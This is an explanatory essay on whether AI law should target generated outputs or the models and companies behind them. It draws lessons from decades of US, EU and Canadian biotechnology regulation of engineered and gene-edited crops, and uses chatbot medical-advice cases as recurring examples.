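# Regulating AI outputs versus regulating the systems that generate them

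## What is the difference between regulating an AI output and regulating the system behind it?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new material on request, such as text, images, computer code, or designs for molecules. A law meant to limit the harm it does can regulate the material, or the software and the company behind it. For example, a ban on fake sexual images of real people applies to outputs, while a duty to test a chatbot before release applies to a system.

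People who write about AI usually compare the choice between regulating outputs and regulating systems to a debate in biotechnology. Regulators there have argued since the 1980s over whether a crop's traits or the technique used to make it should trigger regulation. US policy is based on the traits, and EU law on the technique.

### Outputs, models and systems

An output is one thing that a generative system produces, such as a text, an image, a decision or a molecular design. The model is the trained program that generates it, and consists largely of numbers called weights or parameters. A system is the model together with the filters, tools, instructions and interface through which people use it. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4o is one of the models that OpenAI has run inside it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI laws borrow, also describes a model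 as a core component of a system, the part that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs.

The line between model and system is less settled than those definitions suggest. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed policy documents, technical standards and academic papers and found that they use the two terms inconsistently. They propose defining the model as only the trained weights and the architecture, which specifies how the weights turn an input into an output. This definition excludes the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot (the system prompt) and a database the chatbot searches for facts, but it includes a small set of extra weights trained to specialise a model. Whether a filter is part of the model depends on whether it has trained weights of its own.

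Courts and regulators have already had to deal with this difference. In September 2025, according to Sun and colleagues, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual text was inherent in the model. The court looked at what they had added, including modified system prompts and safety settings, and held them responsible. In Italy, the data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT in 2023, partly over personal data in the training material. Its order applied to the service, although the data had already shaped the model's weights. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, but did not publicly clarify whether it had removed the data.

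Anyone who writes a rule on outputs has to account for how many there are, which follows from how a model works. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes language model training as filling in blanks. The developer hides words in a large body of text, and training adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the missing words well. For chatbots, the missing word is usually the next one. This stage doesn't train the model for one particular job, so the same model can later draft a contract, debug code or discuss a headache.

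To write an answer, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. If z is a token's score, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Suppose a user has described a sudden, violent headache and the answer so far runs "You should". If the only candidates are "call", "rest" and "drink", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, then at T = 1 the software picks "rest" in about 24% of draws. At T = 0.5 the share drops to about 12%, with exactly the same weights. A real model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. Even with two plausible candidates at each step, a 50-token answer has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, which is more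 than a quadrillion.

Small changes in the question matter too. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues put ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. They assigned most of them a chatbot running one of three models, which newer models have since overtaken. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, the other to seek emergency care. Because the trial used several models, the contrast may partly reflect a difference in model, along with wording and chance.

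### Trigger, examination and duty

People debating AI law often conflate what makes a rule apply, what the regulator then examines, and who has to comply.

A regulatory trigger is the fact that brings something under a rule. The term is common in biotechnology, where *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques* (Eckerstorfer, Engelhard and colleagues, 2019) compared the rules of nine countries and the EU. It classed the triggers in the United States and Canada as characteristics of the plant, and the others as mainly the use of certain techniques. Yet once a plant fell under the rules, regulators in all ten places assessed its risks on very similar principles. A developer therefore can't tell from the trigger how thorough the assessment will be or what it will cover.

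Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that an AI statute could likewise use a property of a model to decide which companies it covers, then regulate those companies much more widely. For example, the companies might have to vet staff who could sabotage a safety system, which no inspection of the model would cover.

Those who might have to comply include the company that trained the model, a firm that adapted it, the business that offers it to the public and the person who uses it. Wang and colleagues argue that responsibility was easier to assign for older AI tools with a single task, such as hiring, because the developer knew what the tool was for. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems, cannot foresee much of what others will do with it. Once another firm has retrained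 the model for its own purposes, nobody can cleanly separate the two firms' contributions.

Under product liability, the law that holds sellers responsible for defective goods, an injured person can hold every seller in such a chain liable, and the court leaves the sellers to sort out who finally pays. A component supplier is liable only if the component was itself defective, if its integration into the larger product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that integration. "Product" has a different sense in biotechnology, where "product-based" regulation means rules that depend on the traits of an organism or food, however it was made. Product liability doesn't depend on that distinction, and a claim that a chatbot is a defective product may well depend on how the company designed and tested it.

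### One piece of bad medical advice under four rules

Take the user with the violent headache again, and suppose that the chatbot's advice is to lie down in a dark room.

A rule on the output would apply to the advice itself, regardless of how the model produced it. It might make the provider liable for health information that a competent clinician would recognise as dangerous, and a court would then compare the answer with accepted medical practice. Such a rule can be enforced only if someone has the answer. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man of 60 who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and who arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. The physicians had no access to the conversation and could not establish what advice he had received. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5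 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and carried no specific health warning. The number of answers also makes it hard to check them one by one. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports that 43 million patients in the United States put medical questions to chatbots at least once a month.

A rule on the use would apply when someone uses AI for a medical purpose. It could require prior approval for that purpose, or a clinician's review before the patient acts. The difficulty is deciding whose purpose counts. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to service terms under which the company's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A law based on the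 company's stated purpose may not cover the headache conversation, while one based on what people actually do may cover nearly every general chatbot.

In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Ball separated rules on use from rules on conduct. His example is fraud, which is the same offence whatever technology the fraudster uses. The medical counterpart is the ban on practising medicine without a licence, which lawmakers wrote without AI in mind.

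A rule on the system would require the provider to work on the chatbot before and during its release. The provider might have to add a filter that recognises emergency symptoms, change the system prompt so that the chatbot asks follow-up questions, and keep records of its tests. A provider that skipped the tests would be in breach even if no bad answer had come to light, though one bad answer would not necessarily be a breach. The rule's effect depends heavily on what the provider has to test. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Some users left out symptoms, and some did not take up correct suggestions. Testing the model alone would have missed this, and the researchers recommend tests with real users before public release.

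A rule on the developer would start from the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law covering any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A regulator could examine how the firm decides that a model is ready for release, how it follows up complaints and how it protects its secrets. The firm would have the same duties even when its chatbot gave only good advice. Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the headache advice would matter to their regulator mainly as a possible sign of weak testing.

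### Ex ante and ex post rules

Rules can apply before harm occurs (ex ante), as licensing does, or after it (ex post), as liability does. This choice is separate from whether a rule targets outputs or systems. For example, a duty to block dangerous answers before they reach the user is an ex ante rule on outputs, while a damages claim over careless safety testing is an ex post remedy aimed at a system.

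Several people have taken the ex post route by suing over medical advice from ChatGPT. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued the company over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Both suits accuse OpenAI of what amounts to practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

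Under liability rules, the legislature doesn't have to predict every harm, but a claimant needs an injury, some record of what happened and a cause that a court can trace. Wang and colleagues accept that a remedy after the fact may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible damage. They are also sceptical of the ex ante tests that legislators tend to propose, because testing a general-purpose model on its own is a poor guide to how it will behave in a particular setting.

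### Compute thresholds

An ex ante rule on models needs a trigger that regulators can check early, ideally before anyone has used the model. One common choice is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at a total of 10²⁶ FLOP over the whole of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with one trillion weights would cross that threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

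*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding the models that a law should regulate. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, argues for using compute because it correlates strongly with capability among models of a given type, it is fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold exempts smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Models of its type become more capable by using extra computation while they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Legislators can provide for thresholds to be updated, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission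 amend its thresholds.

In the case of the user with the headache, a compute threshold determines only whether the model behind the chatbot falls under the law. Legislators still have to decide when regulators can find the danger by checking only what a generative system produces, and when they have to examine the system itself.

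## How did the United States and the European Union come to regulate biotechnology differently?

In the 1980s the US government decided to regulate genetically engineered organisms under existing laws. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, wrote a new law that applied to organisms based on the technique used to make them. Neither side kept strictly to its approach once officials had to write detailed rules.

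### Asilomar and the first laboratory rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying, say, a gene from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. According to the National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*, oversight designed for the new methods began to emerge in 1974, after scientists wrote to the National Academy of Sciences. That year a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments.

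In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. They concluded that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as bacterial strains too weak to live outside the laboratory. They recommended postponing a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

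The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. An institution had to follow them if it took NIH money and its scientists worked with recombinant DNA. The use of a particular process therefore triggered the first US rules on genetic engineering. NIH relaxed them many times over the following decade.

By then researchers wanted to take engineered organisms outdoors, which the guidelines handled poorly. In 1984 a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from spraying potato plants with bacteria they had altered to reduce frost damage, because NIH had not properly examined the environmental effects.

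### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

In spring 1984 the White House set up a working group to decide whether laws written for older products were adequate for the products of genetic engineering. The group concluded that they mostly were, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) made that conclusion national policy. Agencies would continue to divide the work by what a product was for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate foods, drugs and medical devices, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate pesticides made from microorganisms, and the US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) would regulate plants and plant pests.

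The working group preferred existing laws because they could protect people immediately and gave companies more certainty than a law Congress had yet to write. The group also thought no single statute would work, since genetic engineering could produce things as varied as vaccines and pesticides, which different agencies already regulated.

Some US rules still depended on the technique used. The EPA wanted advance notice from companies making microorganisms that combined genetic material from dissimilar sources. APHIS required a permit before anyone moved or released a "regulated article", which then meant a genetically engineered organism containing genetic material from a plant pest.

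### The 1992 statement on scope

The Coordinated Framework settled which agency was responsible for what, but not how much each should regulate when its statute gave it a choice. Officials disagreed about this for years. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 1992 that the EPA had been trying since 1984 to issue a biotechnology rule under the chemicals law, and had failed mainly because officials within the executive branch disagreed over what the rule should cover.

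The White House proposed a policy for overseeing biotechnology in 1990 and made it final in February 1992. In the Federal Register (1992), the Office of Science and Technology Policy told agencies to look at the characteristics of a biotechnology product and the environment it would enter, "not the process by which the product is created". People who call US policy product-based usually have this statement in mind.

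The office relied on a 1989 review by the National Research Council, which had found that genetically modified organisms are not inherently riskier than unmodified ones. The reviewers thought that knowing the process used to make an organism helps a regulator understand it but does not show whether it needs more or less oversight. The White House had taken the same position in its 1990 proposal, which let agencies use information about the process as evidence of risk and of quality control, but not as the deciding reason for regulating.

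Agencies were also to regulate only "unreasonable" risks, meaning those where the extra safety was worth more than it cost. For example, an agency should not require additional field inspections that would cost $5 million and prevent $1 million in damage.

The policy applied only where a statute left an agency some discretion. The FDA could follow it easily. *FDA's Policy on Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties*, by Maryanski, Flamm and Kahl, describes the agency's May 1992 statement, which covers foods from any new plant variety, whether a breeder crossed two parents or an engineer inserted a gene. Following the policy was more awkward for USDA, because its authority over engineered crops came from laws against plant pests.

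### USDA's plant-pest trigger

A plant pest is an organism that can injure plants or cause disease in them, such as an insect, a fungus or a virus. Congress had authorised USDA to stop the spread of these pests long before genetic engineering existed. In 1987 APHIS used that authority to issue regulations known as part 340. The regulations covered engineered crops through their definition of a "regulated article".

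The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), which is back in force today, has two main conditions. The organism must have been altered with recombinant DNA techniques, and a plant pest must have been the donor of the genetic material, the recipient, or the vector that carried it. APHIS can also regulate an engineered organism if it has other reasons to believe the organism is a plant pest, or if the organism's classification is unknown.

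APHIS's list of pests includes *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by transferring a piece of its DNA into their cells. Genetic engineers replace the tumour-causing genes with the gene they want. Many early engineered crops were made this way, and many also contained short stretches of DNA from plant viruses. They fell under part 340 for that reason, even though the engineers had disabled the bacterium and the crops did not behave like pests.

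Developers could avoid regulation under part 340 by not using plant pests. In 2011 APHIS told the lawn-care company Scotts that it would not regulate a Kentucky bluegrass the company had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. None of the added genes came from a plant pest, and Scotts had shot them into the grass on tiny metal particles. If it had used the plant pest *Agrobacterium* to insert the same genes, it would have needed APHIS's authorisation to plant the grass outdoors.

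The developer of a regulated crop must obtain a permit or, for lower-risk cases, notify APHIS before moving or releasing it. To sell the crop freely, the developer must petition for "nonregulated status" and show that the crop poses no plant pest risk. If APHIS finds that the crop is unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than a suitable comparison plant, it must deregulate the crop without conditions. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2013 in a case about alfalfa that Monsanto and a partner had engineered to tolerate glyphosate. After a Supreme Court decision in May 2025, APHIS stopped preparing an environmental analysis for each petition, reasoning that it has no power to act on the results.

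Practice therefore differed from the 1992 policy at both stages. A crop could be regulated because of the tool its developers had used, and its review left out much of what was relevant under the policy. The main environmental concerns about a herbicide-tolerant crop are that farmers will spray more herbicide and that weeds will become resistant to it. APHIS's plant-pest review covers neither, although the EPA regulates the herbicide itself.

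### The SECURE rule and its reversal

APHIS replaced its part 340 regulations with the SECURE rule in 2020. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), this was the first complete revision of the regulations since 1987, and it shifted the agency's focus from how an organism was made to the organism's properties.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of this part*, the trigger for plants became a new combination of plant, trait and mechanism of action, such as maize made tolerant to a herbicide by an altered enzyme that the herbicide cannot block. If APHIS had reviewed a combination and found no need to regulate it, another company could use it without a fresh review. APHIS also exempted plants with certain single changes that conventional breeding could have produced. SECURE moved US practice closer to the 1992 policy,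 but technique remained part of the trigger because the rule applied only to genetically engineered organisms. A breeder who obtained the same herbicide-tolerant maize by older methods remained outside it.

On December 2, 2024, a federal court in California vacated, or cancelled, the rule. The court held that APHIS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies make and justify their rules. The older regulations came back into force, and APHIS (2025) restored their text to the federal code the following June.

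The court's order affected only future cases. APHIS (2024) said that its earlier permits, reviews and replies to developers about exemptions remained valid. A company whose exemption APHIS had confirmed in November 2024 could keep it, while a competitor who came forward with the same edited plant a month later had to follow the older definitions.

In May 2026 USDA began to consider replacing part 340 altogether. It said in a request for information that decades of reviews had found no material difference in risk between engineered and conventional plants and microorganisms. It gave the public until the end of June to say whether they knew of any such difference and, if there was none, whether APHIS should keep distinguishing engineered organisms in its plant pest regulations. One option was to move them into part 330, which covers the movement of plant pests generally. The use of genetic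 engineering would then no longer bring a plant under special rules.

USDA had already scheduled a smaller change. *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a planned proposal to exempt plants and microbes that the EPA regulates, along with products that USDA had previously reviewed and released. USDA meant to publish the proposal in July 2026 but had not done so by August 3. The petition process was still running in the autumn, and on November 9 APHIS announced that it had received a petition for an engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

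### The European directives

In the late 1980s several European countries were writing their own laws on genetic engineering, and the differences threatened trade between them. The European Community responded in 1990 with Directive 90/220, a common set of rules for releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment. It defined a GMO as an organism with genetic material altered in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. Its annexes listed which techniques counted as genetic modification and which did not.

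Anyone who wanted to release a GMO in the European Union first had to submit a risk assessment and get consent. The assessment covered the particular organism, including its traits and where it would grow. European regulators thus decided which organisms to examine based on the technique used to make them, then examined them much as the 1992 US policy recommended.

Directive 2001/18 replaced the first directive in 2001, when European governments had largely stopped approving new GM crops. It limited initial consents to ten years and required monitoring after release. Two regulations followed in 2003, one on GM food and feed and the other on labelling and tracing GMOs through the supply chain.

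Both directives exempted mutagenesis, the practice of causing mutations in an organism's own DNA. For decades, plant breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or DNA-damaging chemicals, grown the seeds, and kept the few plants in which a random mutation had produced something useful. These plants are GMOs under the 2001 directive's definition, but developers don't need GMO consent for them. The legislators explained that breeders had conventionally used the exempt techniques in a number of applications and that the techniques had a long safety record. They based the exemption on experience with the resulting plants but defined it by technique.

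### The 2018 judgment on new mutagenesis

The 2001 directive did not make clear whether the exemption covered mutagenesis techniques invented later. Genome editing made the question pressing. With tools such as CRISPR, a scientist can cut DNA at a chosen place and change a few of its nucleotides (the "letters" of the genetic code) without adding a gene from another species.

In the case that decided the matter, Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other groups objected to France's exemption for all mutagenesis and sought a ban on herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape bred using the technique. France's highest administrative court referred the questions to the Court of Justice of the EU (Case C-528/16).

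On July 25, 2018, the Court held that organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only techniques with a long safety record. Mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 did not qualify. The judges reasoned that the risks of the new techniques might be similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and that a wider exemption would undermine the directive's precautionary purpose. They also left member states free to regulate the exempt plants, within the limits of EU law.

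As a result, a plant with one edited nucleotide needed full GMO authorisation, while a plant with the same change among hundreds of random mutations did not. In a 2021 study, the European Commission concluded that the GMO laws were not fit for regulating some of the newer plants, partly because laboratories cannot always tell an edit from a natural mutation. The Commission proposed separate rules for them in 2023.

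### The 2026 regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), numbered 2026/1388, covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. Targeted mutagenesis means changing DNA at chosen places. Cisgenesis means inserting genetic material that conventional breeders could get by crossing related plants. The law calls these "NGT plants", after new genomic techniques. Plants carrying a gene from a species they could not be crossed with remain under the existing GMO rules.

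The regulation divides NGT plants into two categories. Category 1 consists of plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and GMO law does not apply to them. To qualify, a plant made by targeted mutagenesis must meet these limits:

- Each substitution or insertion involves no more than 20 nucleotides. Deletions can be of any length.
- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three of the changes. Changes in introns (stretches that cells remove before making a protein) and in regulatory sequences do not count towards the three.
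- The whole plant has no more than 20 changes per monoploid genome, which is one basic set of chromosomes.

The last limit rises with the number of chromosome sets. Bread wheat has six and barley has two, so a wheat breeder can make three times as many changes. The rules for cisgenic plants are different. A breeder can insert a much longer sequence if it already exists in the crop's breeding pool, but the insertion generally must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes.

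These limits describe the plant's DNA, and a developer shows that a plant meets them mostly with sequence data. For a plant going straight to market, the European Food Safety Authority has 30 working days to check the request, and the Commission then has another 30 to prepare a decision. They verify only that the plant meets the criteria and don't assess its risks, because the legislators had already decided that plants within the limits are as safe as conventional ones.

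A plant cannot qualify for category 1, however small the edit, if the developer intended the edit to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Every NGT plant that does not qualify for category 1 belongs to category 2 and still needs authorisation, but the authorities can adjust how much data they require and can waive monitoring in justified cases. Member states can still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants.

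The law still treats even category 1 plants differently because of how breeders made them. Their seeds must carry the label "NGT-1", a public database will include a summary of the technique, and organic farmers cannot use the plants, but food from them needs no GMO label.

According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, and applies from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the older GMO rules.

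### Canada's plants with novel traits

Canada has the clearest product-based trigger. Its seed regulations require authorisation before anyone releases a "plant with novel traits". A trait is novel if it is new to cultivated plants of that species in Canada and could affect the environment. The breeding technique makes no difference, so a plant from an ordinary cross can qualify. In 1995 Canadian officials reviewed a herbicide-tolerant canola that the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had made by chemical mutagenesis. In the United States, part 340 did not apply to such a plant because its developers had used no recombinant DNA.

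Eckerstorfer and colleagues grouped the US trigger with Canada's, a classification that fits the 1992 policy better than it fits part 340. Canada's approach has its own drawback, because conventional breeders must work out whether a trait is novel, a question their American and European counterparts rarely face.

### One herbicide-tolerant crop made in three ways

Many herbicides kill plants by blocking ALS, an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. A single-nucleotide change in the ALS gene can alter the enzyme enough for the plant to survive. Suppose a breeder wants to give this tolerance to a crop that has no tolerant variety in Canada yet.

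The breeder could treat thousands of seeds with a chemical that causes mutations, spray the seedlings with the herbicide and keep the survivors. The breeder could also edit the one nucleotide directly, or use *Agrobacterium* to insert a tolerant ALS gene from a plant that cannot be crossed with the crop. Farmers would spray all three crops with the same herbicide and could face the same problems with resistant weeds.

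The table shows whether the breeder would need special approval to grow each crop. Food safety rules and approval of the herbicide are separate.

| How the breeder made the crop | Canada | US today | EU under the older rules (until July 2028) | EU under the new regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutagenesis | Authorisation needed, because the trait is novel | Outside part 340 | A GMO in law, but exempt | Still exempt |
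| Genome editing of one nucleotide | Authorisation needed, because the trait is novel | Outside part 340 if the breeder used no plant pest | Full GMO authorisation needed | Category 2: authorisation needed, with some relief |
| Foreign gene inserted with *Agrobacterium* | Authorisation needed, because the trait is novel | Regulated until APHIS grants a petition | Full GMO authorisation needed | Full GMO authorisation needed |

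The US entry for the edited crop is the least certain. Many breeders use *Agrobacterium* to deliver the editing tools, then remove the bacterial DNA by further crossing. The definition of a regulated article, read literally, could cover a plant made this way. But before 2020, APHIS told a number of developers that plants with the inserted DNA removed were not regulated.

Canada treats all three crops the same because they share a trait. The US rules depend on whether a crop involves both recombinant DNA and a plant pest, neither of which has much to do with herbicides. The older EU rules depend on when breeders began using a technique and how much experience they had with it.

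The new EU regulation is harder to classify. An equally small edit for drought tolerance would probably have qualified the crop in the table for category 1, making it exempt from the GMO rules. The edited crop does not qualify because legislators objected to its herbicide tolerance. In recital 19, they explained that poorly managed herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying, "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet the exclusion applies only to NGT plants, so the breeder of the crop from chemical mutagenesis needs no GMO authorisation, even though that crop can carry the identical mutation and raise the same concern.

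The legislators could have addressed the herbicide problem in a seed or pesticide law that covered every herbicide-tolerant crop. Instead, they were writing an exception to GMO law, so their rule was meant to address a trait but applied only to crops made with certain techniques. The US had the opposite mismatch, because its stated policy was to ignore technique, yet USDA's regulations made technique a condition for regulating a crop. Neither regime was ever purely product-based or purely process-based, and these labels describe each government's stated approach better than they describe which crops it regulated.

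## Which lessons of the biotechnology dispute carry over to generative AI?

According to the *Meeting report of the OECD conference on "Genome Editing"*, Christine Tibelius of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency argued that breeders can reach the same result in many ways, so a consistent regulator should "regulate products, not processes".

Legislators who want to apply that advice to AI must first decide what the product is. A seed company uses a technique to produce a plant. An AI company uses a great deal of computation to train a model, the model generates a text or a molecular design, and a drug company may turn the design into a medicine. The model, its output and the medicine are each the product of the step before.

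### Three ways to match AI to biotechnology

| Process | Product | What "regulate the product" would mean | Example of a process-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating something with an AI system | The text, image or other output | Judge the item by its content and effects, whoever or whatever made it | A duty to label anything AI generated |
| Training | The model | Test what the finished model can do | A compute threshold |
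| Designing something with AI | The crop or drug | Test the crop or drug as if a person had designed it | An extra review for AI-designed crops or drugs |

Two people who want AI law to target the product can disagree about the same law if one considers the product to be the model and the other considers it to be the output. Suppose a legislature requires developers to test whether their models can help someone carry out a cyberattack. This law is as product-based as Canada's seed regulations if the model is the product, because it applies regardless of how the developer trained the model. But if the output is the product, the law regulates a process, and a strict follower of the 1992 US policy would oppose it.

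Wang and colleagues draw a different lesson from GMO law. They want most AI rules to depend on what people use a system for and on the results, and they compare compute thresholds to Europe's practice of regulating crops based on the technique used to make them. The farming equivalent of their proposal would be a rule on how farmers spray herbicide, with no special rule for any seed.

The comparison is closest when a company uses AI to design a crop or a drug, because biotechnology law already covers the result. In *AI-assisted crop improvement* (2026), Keiper, Sanches da Rocha and colleagues argue that AI design tools give regulators no reason to change how they treat crops. All four authors work for BASF, which develops crops and would have to comply with any new rules.

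One of their examples concerns disease resistance. Researchers mapped a large family of receptor proteins across 285 plant genomes, tested hundreds of them and found one in pomelo, a citrus fruit, that recognised several species of bacteria. They then used AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein shapes, to create versions that detect bacteria the natural receptors miss. A breeder could apply this work by editing a similar gene already in a crop, and many countries would treat the result like a conventionally bred plant. Inserting the newly designed gene instead would make the crop a GMO. AI would have contributed the same design in both cases, but existing law would treat the two plants differently.

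Keiper and colleagues add that breeders could reach the same range of results without AI, though less efficiently. They also point out that the design is an early step, after which breeders grow the plants, measure them and select among them over several generations. Breeders would drop a plant that did not behave as the software predicted.

Singh, Zhou and Auclair (2025), in *Reimagining drug regulation in the age of AI*, argue the opposite for medicines. They want regulators to oversee the systems and data behind a drug as well as the drug itself. They point out that the FDA examines the AI when it is part of a medical device, but only the final drug when a company has used AI to design one. In their hypothetical example, a company asks the FDA for permission to test an AI-designed protein with no natural counterpart, and offers AI simulations of patients in place of animal toxicology studies.

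If a company submitted an AI model's results as safety data, the FDA could not judge the product alone, because much of what it knew about the product's safety would come from the model. The BASF paper considers AI that proposes a plant, while field trials and laboratory studies supply the evidence. It accepts that regulators will need to know how well an AI tool works once companies submit its results as safety data. The FDA made a similar distinction in its January 2025 draft guidance, which covers AI that produces evidence for the agency's decisions but mostly leaves out early drug discovery. The product-based approach therefore works for AI-designed crops and drugs as long as someone tests the product without relying on AI for the results.

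### Whether the technique adds risk of its own

Later work has supported the National Research Council's 1989 conclusion that genetic modification is not inherently riskier. The European Academies' Science Advisory Council reached much the same view in 2013, according to *Regulatory challenges and global trade implications of genome editing in agriculture*. In *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth cite a large study by the US National Academies that found no substantiated evidence that the genetically engineered crops then on sale differed from conventionally bred ones in their risks to human health, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. Lubieniechi and her co-authors also count 4,485 risk assessments by government agencies since 1992, all of which concluded that the engineered crops on the market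 were no riskier than comparable crops.

This is strong evidence about the crops that reached the market, but weaker evidence about engineered plants in general, because developers had discarded the failures and regulators had reviewed most of the rest. The crops are also much alike. Herbicide tolerance and one kind of insect resistance account for 99% of the area planted with GM crops, according to *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany* (Ely, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022).

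Critics of gene editing worry most about unintended effects. Editing tools sometimes change DNA in places the scientist did not choose, and Ely and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over how often this happens and how well breeders can correct it. But radiation and chemicals cause far more random changes, and plants bred with them face no such review in Europe. The objection would apply to those plants at least as much.

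*Regulating Genetic Engineering*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, raises a different objection, criticising a defence of GM crops for barely mentioning the possibility that nobody has a sound basis for estimating some probabilities. A good record with two familiar traits would not provide a basis for estimating those probabilities for an unfamiliar trait.

In its 2026 regulation, the EU treated the technique as a reason for caution only if it had changed something in the finished plant. The European Parliament and Council decided that foreign DNA does not count against a plant if the breeder removed it before release. But they kept plants with certain rearranged genes out of category 1, because the European Food Safety Authority had found that such plants can carry new hazards.

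The argument carries over well to a single AI output. If someone has a bleed around the brain, advice to lie down in a dark room is as dangerous from a chatbot as from a neighbour. A legislature that wants to punish false accusations or forged photographs has little reason to consider what software produced them.

The principle of judging a product by its properties rather than by how it was made carries over badly to AI systems. A fake sexual image does the same harm whether a forger makes it with ordinary photo-editing software or a user makes it with an image generator. But comparing individual images would not show that the generator lets people produce them immediately, cheaply and at scale, which Wang and colleagues say makes them harder to find and remove.

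A generative AI model also lacks the conventional counterpart that made the crop findings possible. Regulators usually compare an engineered plant with a nearly identical unmodified one that people have grown safely for years. Keiper and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is harder, and that regulators may need more evidence, when an engineered organism differs greatly from its counterpart or has no history of safe use. An AI regulator can compare a new model only with earlier models, which have been in use for a few years at most and may lack the abilities that cause concern.

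### Whether developers switch to unregulated techniques

Burk (2015), in *Perverse Innovation*, argued that the EU's technique trigger had changed how seed companies work. Because the EU regulated recombinant DNA strictly and mutagenesis hardly at all, companies turned to mutagenesis, using chemicals and radiation to produce traits such as herbicide tolerance. Burk called this innovation perverse because the companies were using their ingenuity to avoid a rule, possibly producing riskier plants. Wang and colleagues use the same example to warn that AI companies will design their systems to fall outside any rule that names a technology.

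Burk's claim about risk is hard to reconcile with the finding that technique adds no risk by itself. If that finding is right, a company that switches to mutagenesis wastes effort but doesn't endanger anyone. Critics of EU law who use both arguments have to weaken one of them.

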